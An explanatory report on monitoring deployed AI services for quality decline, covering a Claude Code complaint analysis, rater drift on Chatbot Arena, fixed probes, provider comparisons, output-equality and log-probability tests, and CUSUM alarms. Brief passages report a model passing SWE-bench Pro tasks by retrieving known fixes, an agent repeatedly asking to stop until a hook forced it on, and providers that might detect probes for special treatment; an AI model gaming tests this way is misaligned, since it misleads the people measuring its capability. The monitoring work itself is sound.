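The retailer can reduce the last column's effect by counting each customer once. Some actions in a log may also come from software rather than a person. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that when Claude Code starts new sessions by itself, the prompts it writes can look like a human's. A check of 100 supposedly human messages from METR's most advanced user found none that were obviously misclassified, so the problem was probably small in that data.

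### The Laurenzo analysis

In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become unreliable for complex engineering. She posted under a username, and PC Gamer reports in *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* that people connected it to her through a LinkedIn post. She based her complaint on an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of "thinking", the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers or acts.

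TechRadar described this as the company's analysis and reported Laurenzo's statement that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences. However, the data seem to come from one person. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and called the logs "my extensive data". They cover four programming projects from 30 January to 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, wrote the analysis.

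The logs show large changes in how the agent worked and how often its user stopped it.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March | 24 March to 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.0 (weekly figures) |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
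| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break the surrounding code, so the first two measures are plausible signs of worse work. They also don't depend on the user's mood, unlike the interruptions.

The most widely repeated figure, a count of how often a script called a stop hook fired, is weaker evidence. The user had written the script to search the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue?" and force the agent to carry on if it found one. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But the user added each phrase after the agent had tried to stop, and the analysis doesn't establish that the hook was running earlier, so the lack of earlier firings may only mean that the hook didn't exist yet. The published numbers also disagree, since the breakdown by type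 of phrase adds up to 149 and the one by date to 176.

The user's workload changed at the same time. He ran one to three sessions at once in February, and between five and more than ten, across ten projects, in early March. New projects may need a different mix of reading and editing, and someone supervising ten agents may interrupt them for different reasons. The analysis acknowledges the expansion but still attributes much of the extra computing to worse quality. It reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The February figure is almost certainly incomplete, because the same table lists 5,608 user prompts that month and each should have produced at least one request.

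There are also few records from the good period. It contains 72 edits to unread files, which were 6.2% of all edits, so the total was about 1,160, compared with roughly 14,900 in the period from 8 March. More tool calls would not solve this, because they all come from one person's projects and are no more independent than Miller's groups of questions about the same passage. This one engineer produced almost as many sessions as the 52 people in SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public collection of 8,058 coding-agent sessions.

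### What Anthropic confirmed and what remains disputed

The analysis identified reduced thinking as the cause. Claude Code had begun hiding the text of its thinking in early March, so the analysis estimated the text's length from an encoded signature attached to each thinking block. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month and 560 in the first days of March.

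Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied on GitHub and copied the reply to Hacker News. He said that hiding the text changed only the display, not the thinking itself, but he named two changes that could have affected how long the model thought. On 9 February Claude Code had adopted adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and in early March it had lowered the default effort to medium.

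Consistent with Cherny's point about the display, the analysis estimates that the median length of thinking was about 600 characters after 12 March, when Claude Code hid all thinking, slightly more than just before. But the estimates are hard to reconcile with any simple explanation based on the length of thinking, because interruptions rose sharply while the estimated length barely changed.

| Claim in the analysis | Anthropic's position | How far the evidence goes |
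|---|---|---|
| Thinking became shorter in February | Adaptive thinking could have affected it | The cause is plausible, but the size of the fall is an estimate |
| Quality fell as Claude Code hid its thinking | The change affected only the display | The dates coincide, but so do those of the lower effort setting |
| Work became worse in March | The lower default and, from 26 March, the caching bug made Claude Code worse | Anthropic confirms a decline, though not its size for this user |
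| The agent read less from mid-February | The postmortem's earliest fault dates from 4 March | Unexplained |
| Anthropic rationed thinking at busy times | It denied that the changes were due to a shortage of computing capacity | The logs do not establish it |

The rationing claim relied on differences between hours of the day. After 8 March, however, estimated thinking was 17.7% shorter outside working hours than during them, the reverse of what users had suspected. One striking late-night figure came from only 13 blocks. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported Anthropic's denial, which outsiders cannot check either.

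February is still the main gap. Anthropic's postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among its three causes, but Cherny had pointed to it in a reply to another user, after reading five transcripts the user had shared. The model had invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it did no thinking, while turns with deep thinking were correct. The user's sessions were already set to high effort, so the lower default could not explain the errors. After Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off, one person reported a huge improvement and another continued to get poor results. Five transcripts and two user reports are too few to show how much adaptive thinking contributed, but they are a good reason to test it.

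### When users become harder to please

Chen and colleagues investigated whether people judge models more harshly over time even when the models stay the same. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models and chooses the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until after the vote. The study used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanging models, each either a dated version published by its developer or a model with fixed parameters that anyone could download.

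In simplified form, the main calculation was:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for that pair + β × months since May 2023

Because each pair has its own baseline, β reflects only how verdicts on the same two models changed. It was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), and the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. That share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

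Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the time, with no trend in 2024, so people did not become worse at telling the models apart. Voters' standards seem to have risen. A change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise, because votes from the same identifier became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

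The most obvious alternative explanation is that users began asking harder questions. After controlling for language, subject and seven measures of difficulty, the researchers still found a rise of 1.63 points a month. They could not compare votes on identical questions because the public data contain no prompts. For a set of frequently repeated prompts, the estimate was similar (1.61 points) but too imprecise to rule out no change. A provider can also run a fixed model on faulty software, as happened in August 2025, but this is unlikely to explain a rise that appeared across models from many developers.

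The study has other limits related to its voters. Arena's voters chose to spend time comparing chatbots, and 92% of the votes date from 2024. Voter identifiers are based on network addresses, which several people can share. The study also cannot distinguish voters who demand more from voters who have learned to spot more errors. It has no record of which other AI systems they used, so the data are consistent with the idea that better models raised their expectations but do not prove it.

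An operator could mistake this drift for a fault. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 appeared to get significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. That average fell to 0.19 points when Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly change measured on pairs that did not include the model in question. The retailer could make a similar correction by asking a panel of customers to rate current answers alongside saved ones. If rejections rose by six points for the current answers and five for the saved ones, only one point of the rise could be attributed to the assistant. The six-point rise would still matter if customers' needs had really changed, so the retailer should keep both figures.

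### What complaints can establish

Rising standards do not explain most of the Laurenzo analysis's findings well. On Arena, the share of rejections grew by about a tenth of its average level each month, while the engineer's interruptions rose more than sixfold between early February and mid-March. Higher expectations might make someone interrupt more often, but they would not directly make an agent open fewer files. A change in workload is a more plausible explanation, and neither study can rule it out.

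A single complaint can establish that a particular failure happened if it includes the conversation and enough detail for someone else to check. One customer's screenshot of a 30-day refund promise would prove that the retailer's assistant was giving outdated advice. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the 2026 faults. If a cluster of complaints starts on one date or comes from one version of the product, engineers also know where to look first.

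Complaints alone can't establish how common a fault is or whether average quality has fallen. Their number depends on how many people use the product, how easy it is to complain and whether a complaint has just been in the news. To measure a decline, the operator needs a fixed comparison, such as the same tasks repeated over time. A low number of complaints doesn't prove that the system is working well, either. A customer wrongly told that she can return three-week-old shoes has no reason to complain until the retailer refuses the return.

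### Privacy and diagnosis

To find the cause of a bad answer, an engineer usually needs to see the conversation. It may contain confidential code or a customer's bank details, so companies restrict who can read it. In 2025, those restrictions slowed Anthropic's investigation. Cherny could read the five transcripts because a user had sent their feedback IDs. A commenter on Hacker News asked whether Anthropic's staff could open any session that way, and noted that some large employers forbid such access entirely.

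Reading only what users submit respects their choice but has the same bias as explicit feedback, because engineers see only the conversations of people who complain. Anthropic introduced *Clio* (2024) to learn about the other conversations without having staff read them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main steps. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations (for example, fewer than 50) or too few users. A model summarises each remaining group, and another check grades the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

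Clio's developers acknowledge that personal details might survive several of these protections if the same weakness affects all of them, and that a summary could expose a community without identifying any individual. They audit the system regularly. *CLIOPATRA* studies how an attacker could extract private information from the summaries.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) later applied privacy-preserving analysis to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, nearly 60 times as many as the Laurenzo analysis and far more than any user could study. It examined what people worked on, how they divided the work with Claude and whether they succeeded. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. An operator comparing behaviour before and after a release should therefore check whether the mix of users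 changed.

Aggregation makes faults harder to diagnose. If a fault affects ten of the retailer's conversations a day, a minimum group size of 50 would hide it for at least four days, even if the software put all of them in the same group. January's refund fault is common enough to exceed that minimum easily, but a summary showing only that customers ask about refund periods would look normal. To reveal the fault, the descriptions would also have to record what the assistant answered.

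Operators could track some behavioural signs without collecting any session text. A program on the user's computer could count how often an agent edits files it has not read, or how often a stop hook fires, and send only the totals. The Laurenzo analysis proposed monitoring stop-hook rates across all users as an early warning. The data would then come from many people's work instead of one engineer's unusual workload, which would make a sudden rise after a release much easier to interpret. Engineers would still need some users to share their sessions before they could find out why the count had risen.

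## Repeating fixed tests and comparing with a reference

A probe is a fixed test request that the operator repeatedly sends to the live service. If the answers to a probe are worse this week than last week, a change in customers' expectations can't be the reason.

### How a probe works

Suppose the retailer writes 100 questions for its support assistant and invents customers and orders to go with them. Every hour a program opens the public website as each of these customers. One asks whether she can return shoes she bought 21 days ago. Her question goes through the same harness, model and hardware as a real customer's. A rule or an LLM judge marks the answer, and the program stores the result with the time and the software versions. It then compares the pass rate with a baseline, such as the rate during a fortnight when staff had checked the assistant thoroughly.

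The retailer knows the right answers in advance, so it doesn't have to wait for staff to mark the assistant's replies. It can also choose questions that a healthy assistant almost never gets wrong, which makes a small fault easier to find. Finding the early misrouting of August 2025, which affected 0.8% of requests, would take about 39,800 benchmark tasks in each arm. If the healthy assistant always passes the probes and a fault of that size makes every affected probe fail, 373 probes give a 95% chance of at least one failure. The retailer would send that many in under four hours.

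However, an assistant may still answer an easy question correctly when something is wrong, as Claude often did after an isolated mistake. If only one affected probe in ten failed, the retailer would need about 3,700 probes, which would take about a day and a half. If the assistant also failed probes occasionally when working normally, a single failure would be weak evidence of a problem.

Each probe should start a new conversation. With sticky routing, 100 questions in one conversation will probably all go to the same server, so the other servers would not be tested.

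Probes can also miss a change outside the system, such as January's cut in the refund period. The system still gives the same answer about the shoes, so a program that only compares new answers with old ones will detect no problem. The expected answer has to come from the policy in force on the day of the test.

### What probes miss

A fixed set of questions covers only the situations its writers anticipated. Probes that always open a fresh session, for example, would have missed Claude Code's caching bug. The retailer can reduce this gap by basing some probes on real conversations, with the personal details replaced, and by adding new ones every month. It should run old and new probes side by side for a while, because otherwise a change in the questions could look like a change in the assistant.

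Models can pass public test tasks by looking up the answers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined how models passed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes at its maximum effort setting, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A model may keep passing a probe whose answer it can look up, even as its own problem-solving gets worse.

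The service may also treat test traffic differently from customers' requests. This can happen by accident, as when Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code. Some providers also save answers and reuse them for similar requests, so a probe that repeats the same words every hour could receive last month's answer. A dishonest provider could recognise the probes and give them special treatment. Varying the probes' wording and timing, and sending them from ordinary accounts, makes reused answers and special treatment less likely.

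Cost limits how often anyone can run a large test. DailyBench, a public project, tested five language models four times a day on a set of standard benchmarks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days. A company could easily afford that, but coding agents cost far more to test because each task can take many steps.

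### A public tracker for Claude Code

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the model developers, runs a daily public test of Claude Code. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the test, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The test always uses the newest release of Claude Code and the best available model. Its tasks come from a subset of SWE-bench Pro chosen to limit the risk that models have already seen the answers.

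MarginLab runs Claude Code directly instead of running the model in a custom harness. This matters because the harness can change the score considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's models consistently scored higher in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, than in a plain command-line harness. The gap ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. A tracker with a custom harness could also miss faults in the harness customers use, such as those of spring 2026.

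The tracker runs 50 tasks a day and combines the results by week and month. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change in pass rate needed for statistical significance at the 5% level. A real drop of that size would reach significance only about half the time, so the last column estimates the drop that the tracker would detect 80% of the time.

| Results combined | Change needed for significance | Drop detected 80% of the time |
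|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | about 20 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | about 7 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | about 3.3 points |

A single day's result can therefore reveal only a severe failure. A three-point drop that lasted four days, as Anthropic's word limits did, would end long before the tracker could confirm it. The tracker can detect slower declines. In early 2026 qwesr123, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, pointed other Hacker News users to a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. Because the tracker tests the model, the harness and the servers together, that figure alone can't show which had changed.

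OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. MarginLab selects its tasks, so its share of broken tasks may be lower. If 30% of a tracker's tasks rejected every correct solution, a fault that lowered success on the other tasks by ten percentage points would lower the overall score by only seven.

### When the test environment changes the score

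A coding agent writes and runs programs while it works, so its score also depends on the computer the tester provides. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect by running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In its strictest setting, Anthropic enforced the recommendation as a hard limit and shut down the agent's environment as soon as it went over, even for a moment. Other settings let the agent use more than the recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit.

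| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly served to prevent crashes. It barely affected the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of software packages. This works with generous memory, but with little memory the environment crashes during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Some other models use a leaner approach by default. The memory limit therefore affects which models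 look best as well as how high they score.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing memory fivefold raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this.

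Even with identical settings, an agent's score varies from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark in the same family. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single pass through the tasks they picked. Some testers cannot run every task. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that OpenAI used only 477 of that benchmark's 500 problems for two of its models because of infrastructure difficulties.

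Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings. The same caution applies to a tracker that compares a service with its own past. Moving the tests to a smaller machine could lower the scores even if the model has not changed. Testers can check for this by also running a downloaded model in the same test environment, hosting it on their own hardware and never updating it. If both models' scores fall, the environment is the likely cause.

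### One model at different providers

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight (downloadable) model, such as gpt-oss. Comparing their services with each other, or with a reference implementation, can expose faults that have been present since launch and so would not show up in a comparison with a service's own past results.

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, tested gpt-oss-120b through several providers on the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It ran the test 32 times on each provider and requested high reasoning effort. Willison (2025) recorded the results and a follow-up update of 20 August in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*.

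| Provider | First median score | Score on 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex AI | Not listed | 83.3% |

The competition has 30 problems, so each step of 3.3 points is one problem. Parasail's median was only one problem below the leaders', and Amazon's apparent decline between the two dates was also one problem. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's four-problem gap arose because it was running an old version of vLLM, open-source software for serving models, which ignored the reasoning setting and used medium effort for every request. CompactifAI's low score is probably due to compression, since it sells compressed versions of models, although the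 company had advertised that the compressed models kept their original accuracy.

Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon's service also trailed the leader outside mathematics, by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and by 4.9% on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions. A different provider led each test, and the scores later improved. Durner quotes a post from the time in which OpenAI's head of developer experience warned that correctness varied between providers because their implementations differed. OpenAI has since added a compatibility test to the gpt-oss code so that providers can check details such as the format of tool calls.

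*K2 Vendor Verifier*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a tool that tests whether other companies' versions of the open-weight model Kimi K2 call tools as Moonshot's own service does. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for an adapted version, it sends each provider the same conversations and compares the responses with stored ones from Moonshot. It measures how closely the provider's model matches Moonshot's in when it calls tools, and what share of the calls have the correct format.

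Results from 15 November 2025 for the K2 Thinking model show why both measures are useful. Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks' made 1,703, all of them successful. Fireworks' calls were all correctly formatted, but there were 13% fewer of them. Some difference is normal because the model's output is partly random, and Moonshot set the minimum for agreement at 73%.

A common cause of tool-call problems is the chat template, which turns a conversation and its list of tools into the exact text format the model learned in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on vLLM, and advises people to use copies of Kimi K2 with updated templates. Two services running identical parameters could still behave differently if one used the old template.

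Moonshot investigated complaints about low benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of them to incorrect settings for temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and top-p, which excludes the least likely words. Moonshot set both to fixed values for the model's thinking mode in its own service. It then found further gaps between its service and other providers', and concluded that they were widespread. With the Kimi K2.6 model, it released a larger set of tests, each aimed at a particular kind of fault.

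| Test | Fault it can reveal | Score of Moonshot's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Settings check | Provider does not enforce the required settings | Must pass before the other tests |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | Broken image handling, found in five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro, questions about images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, long mathematical answers | Cache bugs and loss of numerical precision that short answers hide | 98.4 |
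| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | Serves as the baseline |
| SWE-bench, coding tasks | Faults in a complete agent | Not given |

The tests take about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so they suit a new installation or a major change better than an hourly check. Moonshot also gives providers early access to models so they can test before customers arrive. However, Moonshot competes with these providers, and its own service is the standard against which theirs are judged. If that service developed a fault, a correct copy elsewhere could fail the comparison.

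### Comparing samples of text

A customer may suspect that a provider has changed a model but have no list of questions with right answers to check it against. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes comparing the provider's outputs with those of a reference, which can be a downloaded copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from both and uses a statistical test to judge whether the two sets could have come from the same model.

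Individual answers differ even when nothing has changed, so the test compares groups. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. If both groups come from the same model, answers from different groups should be about as similar as answers within a group. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

distance = similarity within the reference group + similarity within the provider's group − 2 × similarity between the groups

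Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If answers match at 24% of positions within each group but 20% between the groups, the distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.08. To check whether chance could explain that distance, the test repeatedly mixes the answers, splits them randomly into two new groups and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the test reports a difference.

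With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% across changes such as storing the model's parameters with fewer bits (quantization) and adding a hidden watermark to the model's output. It was much less likely to detect the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They counted a model running at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as correct, and flagged a service only if its outputs differed from both. Eleven services failed, including every one from Perplexity. At the 1% significance level they used, they would expect fewer than one failure by chance. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

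Each test cost less than a dollar. *DiFR* (2025) summarises an alternative by Zhu and colleagues, which takes one answer per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The method then ranks the provider's answer among the local ones using the local model's probabilities. If the models match, every rank should be equally common. This needs few requests to the provider, but only works for models that the tester can run.

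### Tracking token probabilities

A written answer shows which tokens the model chose, but not how probable the others were. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. If a change lowers the probability of one token from 40% to 38%, detecting it reliably from the chosen tokens alone would take about 9,300 answers from each version, by Miller's formula, whereas the log-probabilities show the difference almost directly.

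It is not quite direct, because log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is the same. Other customers' requests in the same batch can affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token in reply, and average the log-probability of each candidate token. Their statistic is the average size of the change across all k tokens:

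S = (1/k) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the earlier average for token i and bᵢ is the later one. Random regrouping, as in Model Equality Testing, shows whether a difference that large could be due to chance.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses few tokens to detect changes in a model when the service returns only text. It searches for short prompts to which two different first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero the model should always choose the likeliest token, but when the top two are practically tied, tiny fluctuations determine which one the service returns. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which only one token appears. Three replies to a tied prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance, so the method uses five prompts. All five would each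 give three matching replies by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

The next table compares the methods on models that the researchers altered by known amounts. The detection score (AUC) is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The prices assume GPT-4.1's rates and a stored baseline.

| Method | What the service must return | Detection score | Price of one check | Hourly monitoring for a year |
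|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Short answers | 0.878 | about $0.37 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Samples of text | 0.670 | about $0.16 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | 0.915 | about $0.0002 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | The first word of each reply | 0.90, in a separate test | about $0.0003 | $2.20 |

For the first three methods, each check uses ten new replies to each prompt. The yearly price covers one new reply per prompt each hour, so a full check would combine ten hours of data. Model Equality Testing does poorly here mainly because it was designed for larger changes, and many of the changes tested were tiny, the smallest being a single step of extra training.

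The cheapest methods need access that some services don't provide. Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities. The researchers found tied prompts for 78% of 131 services. The tied-prompt method failed on Amazon's gpt-oss services because they hide the model's reasoning, which contains its first word. Providers can also interfere with these checks, even unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

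### What a detected change means

Both methods found changes in commercial services. Log-probability tracking covered 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The tied-prompt method flagged eight of 53 services in 23 days. One of the eight had a public explanation in Together AI's changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, newer one.

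None of these detections shows that the answers got worse. In one case at the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Azure's repair of gpt-oss in August 2025 would have triggered the same alarm as a new fault, since it also changed the outputs. Gao and colleagues tested the link with quality by comparing their distance measure with differences in accuracy on coding problems. The two were only moderately related, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392).

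Quality can also be poor when a detector raises no alarm. These methods are extremely sensitive to small changes that affect every request, but they can miss a fault that affects only a few. If a provider misroutes 0.8% of requests, ten samples have only about an 8% chance of including a misrouted one. A one-letter prompt also bypasses the customer's harness, so it cannot reveal an outdated help page or a bug in how an agent stores its reasoning.

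The retailer could use a cheap detector to decide when to run more expensive tests. If the provider returns log-probabilities, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices above. When the detector signals a change, the retailer can immediately run several hundred probes and have staff mark extra answers from that day. If quality has held up, the date of the change is still worth recording, because it may explain a problem that customers report later.

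## Telling a real decline from noise

The support assistant's daily figures vary even when nothing is wrong. If the true failure rate is 4%, staff who check 500 answers a day may find 14 bad ones on Monday and 27 on Tuesday. An alarm rule has to tolerate most of this variation and still trigger quickly when the assistant gets worse. The operator can apply such a rule to the marks that people and LLM judges give the answers. Monitoring only the customers' questions takes less work, because questions need no marking.

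### Tests for changed inputs

A test for input drift compares recent inputs with a reference sample from a period when the system worked well. The test works on numbers, so the operator first reduces each input to a topic, a length or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning).

The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts the inputs into bins and compares each bin's share in the two periods:

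PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of reference inputs in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of recent inputs in that bin. Suppose delivery accounts for 20% of the retailer's questions in October and 50% in December. With two bins, delivery and everything else, the index is 0.3 × ln 2.5 − 0.3 × ln 0.625 = 0.42, which is above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

A two-sample test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as question length, using the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy, which Gao and colleagues used to compare models' answers, also works on embeddings of questions. Teams can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does clearly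 better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

These tests can raise many false alarms when samples are small. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and no drift.

| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of recent records, or 0.18 for 50 records. At that size, at least one of 14 features will almost certainly pass 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size. It also did best at detecting the shift Singh made in people's ages, which maximum mean discrepancy at its default settings hardly ever detected. The study is small, and one of its conclusions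 is doubtful. Singh writes that tightening the threshold to allow for testing many features greatly reduced false alarms, but the published counts are the same with and without the stricter threshold.

Even a reliable drift test shows only that the inputs have changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers, separates changes that a test can detect, those that affect information the model uses, and those that make its results worse. The retailer's December shift is detectable but harmless, whereas January's refund fault leaves the PSI near zero. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that tests for changed inputs assume the relation between an input and its right answer has stayed the same, an assumption that fails here.

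*What Changed?* (2026) shows the same failure experimentally. A classifier that looked only at inputs detected a shift in them within 1,000 samples, but it missed every change in the relation between inputs and answers on two standard artificial benchmarks. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), operators use input drift anyway, although it correlates only weakly with actual loss of performance. It appeals to them mainly because it needs no labels. A drift alarm gives the retailer good reason to mark more answers on the topics that have grown, but little reason to switch the assistant off.

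### CUSUM, a running total of evidence

To detect a decline directly, the retailer needs marked answers and a rule for combining them over time. One widely used rule is the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The retailer chooses a normal failure rate and a higher rate that it wants to detect, here 4% and 8%. A running total then changes with each mark by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that mark's probability at 8% to its probability at 4%. A bad answer is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.08/0.04) = 0.693. An acceptable answer is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.92/0.96) = −0.0426.

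1. Start the sum at zero.
2. For each marked answer, add 0.693 if it is bad or subtract 0.0426 if it is acceptable.
3. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the sum has reached ln 10,000 = 9.21, raise an alarm. Otherwise go back to step 2.

On a normal day, 25 answers include one bad one on average and lower the sum by 0.33. The sum therefore stays close to zero, apart from short climbs when several bad answers come close together. When 8% of answers are bad, 25 answers include two bad ones on average and raise the sum by 0.41, or 0.0163 per answer. The sum then reaches 9.21 after about 9.21 / 0.0163 = 565 answers. The staff mark 500 a day, so the alarm comes after just over a day, plus the time the marking takes. By then customers have received about 45,000 more bad answers than usual.

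Without the floor at zero, a good month would push the sum far below zero, and the detector would be slower to catch a later decline because the sum would first have to climb back to zero.

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives two bounds on how well a CUSUM performs. With a threshold of h, false alarms come on average at least eʰ answers apart, which is 10,000 answers or 20 days here. The average delay in detecting a decline is at most about 710 answers, even if the decline starts at the worst moment. In practice, false alarms are much rarer than the first bound implies, and the last column of the next table gives an estimate of the actual average gap between them for this example.

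| Threshold | Average delay at 8% | Guaranteed gap between false alarms | Estimated real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 | 283 answers | 100 answers | about 9,000 answers (18 days) |
| ln 1,000 | 424 answers | 1,000 answers | about 100,000 answers (over 6 months) |
| ln 10,000 | 565 answers | 10,000 answers | about 1 million answers (over 5 years) |

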